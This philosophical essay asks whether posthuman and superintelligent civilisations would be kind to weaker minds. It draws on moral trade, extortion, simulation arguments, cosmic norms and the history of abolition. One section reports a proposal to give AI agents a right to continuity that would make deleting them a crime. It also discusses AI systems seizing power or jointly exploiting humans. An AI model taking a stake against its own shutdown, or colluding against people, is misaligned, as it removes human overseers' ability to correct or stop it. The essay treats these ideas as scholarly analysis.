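Wealth could help in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that as people get richer, they satisfy their selfish wants, so that even a weak wish to do good would eventually receive most of their money. They doubt it, because some selfish wants have no limit, such as a wish to collect galaxies or build shrines to oneself. Billionaires don't seem to run out of things to buy either. They own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a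 year, about 6% of that income. This is a good reason to doubt that the rich will devote nearly everything to doing good. But giving up cruelty might cost posthumans far less than 6% of their income, if they noticed the victims and cared about them at all.

A posthuman able to edit its own mind could remove its concern for others. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward and knowing that they would face no bad consequences. A superintelligence that identified with its concern for others might likewise choose to keep it. This seems right, but someone as cruel as Caligula could refuse a pill that made him kind for the same reason.

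### A social contract with machines

*Against Coercion* also proposes a way for humans and AI systems to live together without depending on anyone's kindness. Sekatskaya thinks that the world won't stop developing AI, and that humans can't permanently control a superintelligence that is faster and cleverer than they are. She therefore suggests a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give AI systems that are genuine agents ownership of the computing resources they need to exist and a right to continuity, which would make deleting them a crime. In return, they would pay taxes and be liable for breaking the law. Both sides would extend trust gradually.

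Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence would keep to the contract once it had these rights. It would depend on humans to run power grids, supply chains and legal institutions. There would be many AI systems, and if one tried to seize power, the others would join humans in stopping it. Starting a war would also risk the superintelligence's survival, when it could live securely in peace. In terms of the game, she is arguing that P would be low.

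This is plausible while the machines need people. But Sekatskaya accepts that they might eventually automate all physical work. That would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Machines that police one another have a strong interest in preventing any one of them from taking over, but much less interest in preventing all of them from exploiting humans together. Hume thought that men, when united, had the force to maintain their tyranny over women everywhere. Sekatskaya says that the best outcome would be AI systems that had made human moral values part of their own identity, and that no arrangement can guarantee peace.

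Like Gewirth's argument, her contract would give little protection to a mind that can suffer but can't act. She sets aside whether AI systems are conscious, and her conditions for being an agent include acting on one's own initiative, responding to reasons and having a stable personality. She leaves open exactly which systems would qualify, but a mind that can only suffer could not bargain by threatening to withhold its taxes.

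### Whether cruel civilisations destroy themselves

Self-interest might produce kindness in another way. As technology improves, more people may acquire the power to destroy everything, so perhaps the only civilisations that last are those whose members don't want to. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) uses this idea in an argument for faith in God.

An early version, by Cannon (2010), in *Theological Implications of the New God Argument*, reasons that if posthumans' power to destroy grew faster than their power to defend themselves, they are probably more benevolent than we are. The plainest statement comes from Cannon (2016), in *New God Argument (Version 3.3)*, who expects destructive power to keep spreading, so that humanity will probably stagnate or destroy itself unless it becomes more compassionate. The latest version, by Cannon (2026), in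 *New God Argument Version 4.0*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Either our civilisation will probably become extinct before it becomes superhuman, or it will probably centralise power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
2. Our civilisation probably won't become extinct first.
3. Once it is superhuman, it will probably decentralise power.
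4. So superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, examines an earlier version of the argument with the same form and finds it valid only if "probably" means a chance above 50%. He cites a survey in which people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%, but if a 45% chance counts as probable, an event could be both probable and improbable.

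Even with the stricter meaning, someone who accepts the argument may still not expect a compassionate future. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving to become superhuman, and a 60% chance of decentralising power if it does. Even if every decentralised civilisation is compassionate, the chance that humanity becomes one of them is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Cannon could accept this, since his conclusion is about what superhuman civilisations would be like, not whether humanity will become one. He also says the argument doesn't prove compassion. In his view, people have practical and moral reasons to trust that humanity will survive and share power, and anyone who trusts in that should trust in its compassion too.

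The first premise is the hardest to defend. Wójtowicz calls Cannon's reasons for expecting compassion "hardly convincing" and asks who would receive it. Cannon doesn't say whether superhumans would feel compassion for one another, for animals or for AI systems.

To survive its own weapons, a civilisation needs peace only among those who have them. Imagine 100 civilisations that could each destroy themselves. In 20 of them, people are kind to everyone. In another 40, they keep the peace with their equals but exploit the weak. In the last 40, they fight their equals. Suppose half of the peaceful civilisations survive, whether or not they are kind to the weak, but only one in 20 of the warlike ones does. The survivors are then 10 kind civilisations, 20 that exploit the weak and 2 that fight. About 94% of the survivors are peaceful, but only 31% are kind to the weak. That is up from 20% at the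 start, but peaceful exploiters still outnumber kind civilisations two to one.

The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is a clear example of such a peace. European governments agreed there on rules for claiming African territory, partly so that they wouldn't fight each other over it, and no African ruler took part.

Cannon could reply that people who get used to exploiting the weak will eventually turn on their equals. That may be true of humans, but posthumans who can edit their own minds might be able to exploit the weak and still treat their equals well. Or he could say that power will be so widely shared that nobody is weak. That would protect any being that could use its share, but a hen can't deter a farmer, and a simulated peasant has only the power his simulators choose to give him.

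In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) expects intelligent beings to cooperate when their power is about the same, and thinks that enough cooperation becomes practically indistinguishable from compassion. These claims may be right, but they don't cover how such beings would treat minds with far less power.

Civilisations might also survive without compassion. One ruler could disarm everyone else, which is why Cannon lists centralised power as an alternative. His own evidence partly favours it. Wójtowicz quotes him as saying that violence seems to have fallen, and civil liberties to have improved, as governments became more powerful. A civilisation might instead find defences that work against every weapon, or spread so far through space that no weapon could reach all of it.

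One of the older versions that Cannon lists addresses unequal power. If advanced civilisations can probably stop any weaker civilisation within their reach from advancing, then humanity's progress probably indicates a minimum level of benevolence among them. But there may be no such civilisation within reach, or it may not have noticed us. Even if one did notice us and leave us alone, we could infer only that it had no strong reason to interfere. It could still be cruel to other weaker minds, as a farmer who leaves an anthill alone may keep hens in tiny cages.

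### Paying others to give up cruelty

A few powerful people who care about weaker minds might be able to protect them even if everyone else is indifferent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen through moral trade, which Toby Ord developed in *Moral Trade* (2015). In one example from their Forethought essay, most people care little about digital minds' welfare but could improve it cheaply, so the minority who do care can pay them to do so.

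Suppose that 99% of a population of 10,000 posthumans don't care about suffering, and that each of these 9,900 runs a simulation in which people suffer. A painless simulation would cost each of them 1 credit more a year. The other 100 posthumans hate the suffering, and each would pay up to 150 credits a year to end all of it. Together they would pay up to 15,000 credits for a change that costs the others 9,900, so both groups can gain from a deal. If the 100 offer 1.2 credits a year for each simulation, they pay 11,880 in total, or 118.8 each. The suffering ends, everyone who runs a simulation is 0.2 credits better off, and everyone who pays spends 31.2 credits less than the result is worth to them.

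The deal depends on the price of a painless substitute. The minority is willing to pay about 1.5 credits for each simulation (15,000 ÷ 9,900). If the painless kind cost 2 credits more, their offer would be too low, and the suffering would continue. Each member of the minority might also hold back, hoping the other 99 will pay. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such obstacles to shrink, because superintelligent advisers could find good deals and draw up unbreakable contracts. Each of the 100 could then agree to pay on condition that the others did too.

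Peaceful exploiters have less reason to refuse such an offer than to refuse a moral argument, because they would have to give up only a practice, not a value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade works best when one arrangement can almost fully satisfy both sides. In their example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise. Two groups that agree on the importance of worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other. Most uses of a galaxy don't require torturing anyone in it, so opponents of cruelty should be able to trade with nearly everybody. Sadists are the main exception, since they want the suffering itself and would want much more in return for giving it up.

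But the minority must have something to offer. If a single ruler who doesn't care about weaker minds controls all the resources, nobody else can buy those minds' freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count concentrated power among the main obstacles to moral trade, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely any of them is to have the right values.

Payment can also encourage the practice it is meant to end. In the 1990s, Christian groups bought the freedom of slaves in Sudan, and critics including UNICEF argued that the money gave raiders a reason to capture more people. Posthumans who heard that the minority paid 1.2 credits for each simulation might start more simulations to sell.

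### Cruelty as leverage

Such a seller is close to making a threat. In an example from the Forethought essay, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he cares about. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

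The more someone cares about cruelty, the more profitable it is to threaten them with it. Suppose Alice lives among the posthumans who run simulations and has no interest in history, but can run a painful simulation for 0.1 credits. Running 1,000 of them would cost her 100 credits, and the minority would pay about 1,500 to prevent it. She can demand 1,400 not to run them and come back next year with a larger threat. She could demand twice as much if the minority cared twice as much, but would have no reason to think about painful simulations if it didn't care.

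MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Alice would then be richer, and the opponents of cruelty would have less to trade with. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't looked deeply into threats, and say researchers publish little about them because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

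The minority could announce that it never gives in to threats. If Alice believes this, she gains nothing by threatening it. But she knows that the minority cares about weaker minds, so she may suspect that it would give in after seeing a few thousand people suffer. If she tested this, weaker minds would suffer.

Tobias Baumann suggested a cleverer defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). An agent deliberately comes to care about preventing something harmless and otherwise pointless, such as the making of a platinum sphere of an exact size, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. If making spheres is easier than torturing people, a blackmailer will threaten to make spheres, and nobody will be tortured if the threat fails. The agent still loses whatever it hands over when it gives in. The defence also works only if blackmailers believe that the agent cares about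 the spheres. A human would find it hard to care about a sphere as much as about a tortured child, though a posthuman that could edit its own motives might manage it.

A civilisation could try to outlaw threats instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour trying hard to prevent them, even if that takes considerable sacrifices, but they don't think it's obvious that everyone would agree to such laws or that the laws would last. Those who profit from threats have a reason to oppose them. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from honest offers, which depends on what someone would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. A posthuman who has simulated the plague for a thousand years and asks for money to stop is offering a trade, whereas Alice, who starts the same simulation because she knows that somebody will pay her to end it, is making a threat. A court might have to examine their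 motives to tell the two apart, and Alice would have good reason to pretend that she was interested in history.

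## The simulation argument and the fear of stronger powers

A court might stop Alice from torturing simulated people for money, but the civilisation that runs the court may have nobody above it to stop it from doing the same. It can't be sure of that, because it might be living in a simulation itself. Bostrom's simulation argument is a reason to take that possibility seriously. We can also use the argument to calculate how strict a ban on painful simulations would have to be.

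### Why a ban would have to be nearly perfect

Bostrom assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the activity of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. Pearce, on his website HedWeb, sees no evidence that simulated people would be conscious, any more than simulated hurricanes are wet. If they aren't conscious, ancestor-simulations have no victims. But Pearce grants, for the sake of argument, that simulated people could suffer.

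Given Bostrom's assumption, at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

To see why, let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as lived in a real civilisation before it became posthuman. So for every unsimulated person there are f_P × f_I × N simulated ones, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

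f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Posthuman computers would be so powerful that N could be enormous. The fraction would then be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. Bostrom thinks we know too little to favour any of the three alternatives and recommends dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them.

Suppose that a tenth of human-level civilisations become posthuman and that each interested one runs a million ancestor-simulations. If only one posthuman civilisation in a thousand is interested, there are still 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one (0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000), so about 99% of people live in simulations. To keep that share below 1%, f_P × f_I × N must be less than 1/99, which means that f_I must be less than

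(1/99) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. An ethics that 99.9% of posthuman civilisations accepted would come nowhere near this.

Each civilisation would also have to enforce its ethics. Bostrom counts a civilisation as interested if it contains even a few individuals who want to run many ancestor-simulations and have the means. A civilisation might have a billion members, any of whom could run a million simulations. The average member's chance of doing so would have to be below one in 10^16 for the chance that at least one of them does so to stay below one in ten million.

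Policing could make up for weaker morals, but a civilisation would have to control in advance what anyone's computer could run. In this example, the average number of simulations has to stay below about one for every ten posthuman civilisations. If the police always stopped an offender after a single simulation, about a tenth of civilisations could each have one offender. But on Bostrom's estimate of its power, a planet-sized computer could finish each simulation in less than a microsecond, so an offender could run many before the police arrived.

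Bostrom's other explanation for an absence of ancestor-simulations is that posthumans might lose the desire to run them, which would require no enforcement. But almost every individual in almost every civilisation would have to lose it, and Bostrom notes that many humans would run such simulations if they had the means. Losing the desire would also protect weaker minds less than a moral objection would. Posthumans who merely found human history boring might still build workers that feel pain, whereas those who gave up ancestor-simulations because of the suffering in them would have a reason to object to the workers' pain as well.

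### What our own suffering shows

If we learned that we live in an ancestor-simulation, we would know that somebody runs simulations containing cancer and war. At least one posthuman civilisation would therefore lack an effective ban on painful simulations.

One way to resist this conclusion is to suppose that simulators skip the painful parts of our lives and give us false memories of them. Bostrom mentions this far-fetched possibility, but points out that nobody can take it seriously while in pain. Simulators might also fill a world with "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail to fool the few people who are conscious. But most simulated people would be in simulations of a single mind only if there were about 100 billion of those for every ancestor-simulation. A better reply is that the simulators may ban *unjustified* suffering and think that ours is justified. Such a ban could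 be universal and effective without protecting us.

In fact, we don't know whether we live in a simulation, so we can infer much less. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far evidence should change our minds. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that before considering our suffering, we think there is a 50% chance of a universal and effective ban on painful simulations. If there is a ban, we are unsimulated products of evolution and would almost certainly suffer. If there isn't, we may live in a simulation whose makers could have left out the suffering, so the chance that we suffer is slightly lower, say 90%. Given that we do suffer, the probability of a ban is

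(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

Our suffering has slightly raised the probability of a ban, because unsimulated animals suffer anyway.

Our own suffering might be evidence against a ban if posthumans who refused to run painful simulations ran huge numbers of happy ones instead. Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, considers a society that accepts Pearce's goal of abolishing suffering. He thinks it would be morally bound not to simulate our era, and he asks whether it would also be obliged to create as many simulated people as it could and give them long or even immortal lives of bliss. Suppose only one human-like mind in a hundred would suffer under a ban. If we reason as though we were drawn at random from these minds, our chance of suffering under a ban is 1%. Replacing the 1 in the calculation with 0.01 reduces the probability of a ban to about 1%.

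But this way of reasoning is controversial. Bostrom's argument needs only a weaker principle, which applies when people have no information about which group they belong to. In his example, if 60% of people carry a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Someone with a toothache, however, already knows they are not in paradise. Without the stronger assumption, our suffering is weak evidence either way.

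*The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) uses suffering to argue that we probably don't live in a simulation. Simulators would have nearly complete knowledge of their simulation and power over it, so they could prevent our suffering, like God in the traditional problem of evil. Facal thinks they would probably also be good, because only a cooperative species could build such a simulation, and cooperative species come to care about more and more kinds of being. They therefore probably wouldn't create a world full of pointless suffering.

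How much our suffering lowers the probability that we live in a simulation depends on how kind we expect simulators to be. Suppose we start with a one-third chance that we live in a simulation. If there is a 10% probability that simulators would allow suffering like ours, that chance falls to about 5%. If the probability is 90%, the chance falls only to 31%. Facal doesn't estimate the size of this effect. Since his argument assumes that simulators would be kind, it can't be evidence that they would be.

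Their kindness would have to be nearly universal, too. If nine posthuman civilisations in ten refused to run painful simulations and the tenth ran a million of them, there would be 10,000 people in painful simulations for every unsimulated person (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000). Facal therefore needs us to be confident that practically all posthuman civilisations are kind. He expects every intelligent civilisation that lasts long enough to develop a wide circle of moral concern, but he also says that setbacks happen and that cooperative species are not moral saints.

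Facal considers whether a single cruel person might have made our world, and thinks it unlikely that one person would have the resources to simulate a whole universe. According to Bostrom, a simulator wouldn't need to simulate all of it, because it could represent distant stars very crudely and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked at them. Most of the computation would go into simulating brains. If he is right about how much computation that takes, one person with a planet-sized computer could run the simulation.

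Facal also imagines that our suffering might teach the simulators how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. He replies that they could have used characters that feel nothing. But Bostrom thinks it is not obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. If nothing could, even kind simulators who needed accurate human behaviour would have to choose between the people in the simulation and the people it might save.

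Pearce goes further than Facal. On HedWeb he calls suffering "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run ancestor-simulations with conscious inhabitants. He thinks the idea attracts people only because the name is bland. Someone who would enjoy running an ancestor-simulation might be horrified by a proposal to re-create Auschwitz, although a faithful simulation of the twentieth century would do that. Even people who think human life is good on the whole should prefer to use the computer to simulate a paradise.

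This is a good reason to expect kind posthumans to refuse, but it doesn't tell us how many posthumans would be kind. One reply to Pearce is that we can't know anything about posthuman motives. He answers that, if so, we have no reason to think posthumans would pick ancestor-simulations from the immense range of things they could do. But ancestor-simulations would take so few of their resources that they could run them and still do many other things. And if we know nothing about their motives, we can't rely on their compassion either.

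### The fear of being switched off

Posthumans with no compassion might still avoid ancestor-simulations out of fear for their own lives. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) points out that if simulated people run simulations of their own, the original simulators' machine has to do all of the computing. Simulations inside simulations could multiply until the machine ran out of resources. Programmers today usually terminate a program that does this. Anyone who starts an ancestor-simulation therefore risks ending their own world, if that world is also a simulation.

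Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her past. The program will terminate any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program if Margaret is the original, −1 if she is a simulation, and 0 to not running it.

If Margaret decides to run the program, the original Margaret, who reasons as she does, probably ran it too. With a million simulated Margarets, her chance of being the original would be about one in a million, and the expected value of running it would be about −1. But if she decides not to run it, the original probably didn't either, so she is probably the original and could have run it safely. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what we should expect on learning that someone has chosen it, she should not run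 the program. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would cause, may give no stable answer.

Greene thinks posthumans in a similar position should be cautious. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed an extraordinary reason to go ahead.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris adds that a civilisation could be in danger even if the lower-level computers it runs on could easily handle the simulation it starts. The people in that simulation might start their own, and so on, until someone overloaded the machine or a lower-level civilisation shut everything down to protect itself. A civilisation that gives up ancestor-simulations removes a danger to itself whatever others do, whereas countries that give up nuclear weapons may be at the mercy of those that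 keep them. Harris therefore expects restraint even from simulators who don't care about ethics.

Both arguments support Bostrom's second alternative, but they would do little to prevent cruelty. The danger arises when simulated people build computers, whether or not they suffer. Greene says that a computer simulating billions of people in euphoria would need a limited and predictable amount of computation, so it would not pose the same risk. The same is true of one simulating billions of people in agony. Posthumans who feared termination might also avoid simulating our future but still simulate the fourteenth century, including the plague, and stop in 1400, long before anyone in the simulation had a computer.

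The fear might also wear off. Harris points out that someone who successfully runs a simulation has some evidence that they are not inside a simulation whose makers forbid running them. A reckless civilisation that ran one and survived would have less reason to be afraid the next time.

### Behaving well in case someone is watching

Fear would protect weaker minds better if simulators punished cruelty itself, and Bostrom suggested that they might. If simulated civilisations can become posthuman and run their own simulations, there may be many levels of simulators, and no civilisation could be sure that it was at the unsimulated bottom level. Each would have to consider that its simulators might reward or punish it on moral grounds, perhaps in an afterlife. Even the civilisation at the bottom would have this reason to behave well, since it wouldn't know that it was unsimulated. Bostrom calls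 this "a truly virtuous circle", because its good behaviour would give every other civilisation more reason to behave well.

Suppose a civilisation would gain 1 unit from running a cruel simulation. It thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation itself and, if it is, a 10% chance that its simulators would punish cruelty by taking away 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 units, which is more than the 1 unit it would gain, so it has a reason not to be cruel. Unlike the weak party in the repeated game, the victims don't need any power of their own for this deterrent to work.

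But simulators might reward something else. Simulators studying history might shut down a civilisation whose unusual gentleness spoiled their data, and simulators who wanted entertainment might prefer a tragedy. If the civilisation thinks its simulators are as likely to punish kindness as cruelty, and just as severely, the two fears cancel out and it takes the 1 unit. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly object that a different god might punish people for believing in the wrong one.

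A small difference between the two fears is enough for deterrence to work. With these figures, punishment for cruelty needs to be only half a percentage point more likely than punishment for kindness, since 0.2 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 1. But it's hard to know which is more likely. If we live in a simulation, our simulators have let many tyrants die peacefully in power. They may punish tyrants in an afterlife, or they may not object to what tyrants do.

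Deterrence also depends on how likely the civilisation thinks it is to be in a simulation. In this example, even if there is no risk of punishment for kindness, cruelty becomes worthwhile once the civilisation puts that chance below 1%, because 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. A superintelligence might become that confident that it is not in a simulation by studying physics or by running many simulations safely. Harris argues that no discovery we make can assure us that it is safe to run simulations, since what we discover may be part of a simulation. That seems right, but a civilisation could choose cruelty without being sure that nobody is above it, as long as it thought the chance was small enough.

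Some people have hoped to use such doubt to protect humanity from an AI that has taken over the world and doesn't care about people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Nate Soares has argued that clever simulation arguments won't trick a superintelligence into submission. Even if they could, somebody would have to be willing to simulate such AIs and reward the ones that spared their victims. Humans who survived elsewhere might do this for other humans, but it is less clear who would do it for animals such as hens.

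### Whether cosmic norms would protect the weak

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) extends the idea from simulators to every power that might be far above us. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, such as simulators, gods or advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, and that its members may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. They might develop in similar ways and come to want the same things. Or they might want different things but cooperate, through direct contact or by predicting one another's choices from a distance.

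Bostrom thinks we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. The prudential reason is that the host might treat us better if we did. One of the moral reasons is that beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality. He also appeals to courtesy. A guest should follow the house rules even if they seem odd. Someone who shares a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open may have a reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it against their wishes.

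These two examples have different implications for weaker minds. The guest defers to someone with more authority, and a cosmic ethics built on that model would require humans to obey the host without requiring the host to be kind to humans. The strong passenger gives way to people who can't force him to, and if the host's norms were like that, they would protect a simulated peasant. Bostrom's case for respecting cosmic norms doesn't depend on which kind they are.

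Uncertainty might lead a civilisation to support norms against cruelty. Suppose a young civilisation thinks there is a 10% chance that it will end up at the mercy of stronger powers and lose 20 units from their cruelty. Otherwise, it will be the stronger party and could gain 1 unit by being cruel. A norm against cruelty would prevent an average loss of 2 units (0.1 × 20) and give up an average gain of 0.9 (0.9 × 1), so the civilisation should support it. But once it discovers that it is the stronger party, it can only lose from the norm. Bostrom concedes that some prudential reasons of this kind depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may not have. Unless it had bound itself in advance, it would then need to care about morality for its own sake to keep following the norm.

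A civilisation that supports the norm only because of such a calculation might not impress the host. Bostrom suggests that the host may judge both our decision and how we reach it, and remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect".

The norms might favour the strong. Bostrom lists several ways the host could count its members' preferences, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy, and more votes for the more powerful. A simulated peasant might get a vote if votes go to persons, but he has no energy of his own and belongs to no civilisation that the host would recognise. Rules that powerful civilisations make for one another could resemble those of the Berlin Conference, which kept the peace in Europe but did nothing for Africans. If one member can impose its rules on everyone else with almost no effort, the norms are whatever it commands and may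 be as cruel as it is.

Bostrom allows that cosmic norms may let each civilisation use part of its resources for selfish or eccentric purposes. A civilisation could keep every agreement with its neighbours and still torture the minds in its own computers. Even a host that banned extreme suffering everywhere would need some way to detect violations, which might occur thousands of light years from anyone who would object.

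## What the history of moral progress supports

Nobody has observed a posthuman civilisation, but we have a long record of how human morality changed as human knowledge and power grew. Many people find it encouraging. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and slavery is now illegal in every country. European courts tortured suspects for centuries to get confessions, and stopped in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Until 1835, English crowds could legally watch dogs attack a tethered bull. If knowledge keeps growing, the trend might continue, and a civilisation that knew far more than we do might be far kinder to the weak.

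Whether the decline in cruelty would continue in a superintelligent civilisation depends on what caused it. If people gave up cruelty because they came to understand something, more understanding may reduce it further. But if they gave it up because it stopped being profitable, or because a stronger country forced them to, more knowledge might do nothing for weaker minds.

### The expanding circle

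The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that the circle of benevolence widens from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals. Peter Singer used this image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and explained why the circle might grow. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another, and because appeals to self-interest don't persuade others, they have to give reasons that a neutral person could accept. Someone who gets used to reasoning this way will notice that, from a neutral point of view, their own interests matter no more than their neighbour's. Later they may notice that their tribe is one among many, and that other species suffer too. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go, and Steven Pinker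 later wrote of an "escalator of reason".

People can limit their moral concern to their own group without contradicting themselves. "Every tribe should look after its own" is a general rule that a member of any tribe can accept. Singer would ask why membership of a tribe should matter so much. That is a good question, but somebody has to be in a position to ask it, and a simulated peasant is not, because posthumans have to justify themselves only to one another.

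### Moral truth as the explanation

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral realism best explains why societies have become more liberal. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. The trend covers attitudes to slavery, torture, war, votes for women, racial segregation and empire. Europe's murder rate also fell, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer thinks the trend can't be random drift, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

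He compares morality with science. Ancient peoples told incompatible stories about where the Earth came from, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree. We would expect this convergence if there were facts to find and people had some ability, however poor, to find them.

Huemer argues that most people absorb the values of their society, but a few are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, since tolerating atheists was too far from what his society believed. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influential jobs. He can therefore explain abolition by the injustice of slavery without treating injustice as a physical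 force. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust, then abolition was likely sooner or later.

If Huemer is right, history supports more than the modest claim about the descendants of humans, because aliens and machines could discover the same truth. But the strength of his evidence depends on whether societies changed their minds independently. Suppose a society with some access to moral truth has an 80% chance of turning against slavery, and a society without it has a 50% chance. If ten societies turn against slavery independently, the odds that people have such access rise by a factor of (0.8 ÷ 0.5)^10, or about 110. If nine of the ten copied or obeyed the first, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6.

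Many countries did copy or obey. The Forethought essay points out that a number of them abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and in 1873 Britain threatened to blockade Zanzibar unless the sultan closed its slave market. Pressure can change beliefs as well as laws. The essay's example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely.

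Campaigns also influenced one another, which weakens the argument from coherence. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, who organised the first American women's rights convention in 1848, had met at an antislavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. This influence can explain why the two causes had similar principles without appealing to moral truth.

A realist can reply that most countries also learned their astronomy from a few others, which doesn't make the astronomy less true. But people can check many astronomical claims with a telescope, and realists and antirealists disagree about whether there is any comparable way to check a moral claim.

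### Whether values are still converging

The World Values Survey, which has surveyed people around the world since 1981, is the largest source of evidence on whether societies are moving in the same direction. Its latest complete wave, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with the related European Values Study, it covers 92 countries and territories and more than 156,000 respondents. According to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, an eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run until 2026.

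The World Values Survey places each society on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and measures how much religious doctrine matters. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values and measures how freely people can plan their own lives. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated, and concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression".

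Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey and found that countries' values have diverged. They calculated each country's average answer to each of the 40 questions asked in every wave, then measured how widely those averages were spread. Across 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, the spread tended to grow on 27 of the questions. It grew most on questions of tolerance, rising by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

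Countries can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canada's average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Huemer could say that Hong Kong is following more slowly. But he can't say this about Pakistan, where the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children rose from 32% to 49%, while in Australia it fell from 39% to 18%. Jackson and Medvedev found that support for the most divisive liberal values was stable on average across Asia and Africa. They also found that the divergence slowed over time, so it may not continue.

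In Europe, values seem to follow alliances. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western values, while a new cultural divide opened on the continent. Influence between neighbours explains this more easily than independent discovery does.

We can't learn much about cruelty from these findings. The seven questions on which countries diverged most concern homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. Someone could give the most liberal answer to all seven without ever having thought about how farm animals live.

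### How slavery ended

Abolition is the optimist's best case, because it was a huge change that almost nobody now regrets. But it came long after people first recognised that slavery was wrong. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, and slavery continued for fifteen hundred years after Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned it outright in the fourth century.

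Technical progress at first made slavery worse. The cotton gin and mechanised mills greatly increased the demand for cotton, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Historians still dispute why Britain, which had been the leading slave-trading nation, turned against slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it did so when its Caribbean sugar colonies were declining and its industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so Britain acted against its own economic interests. Nigel Pleasants takes a position between these in *Moral Argument Is Not Enough* (2010), arguing that moral arguments against slavery could succeed only once people had seen from wage labour that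 an economy could do without slavery.

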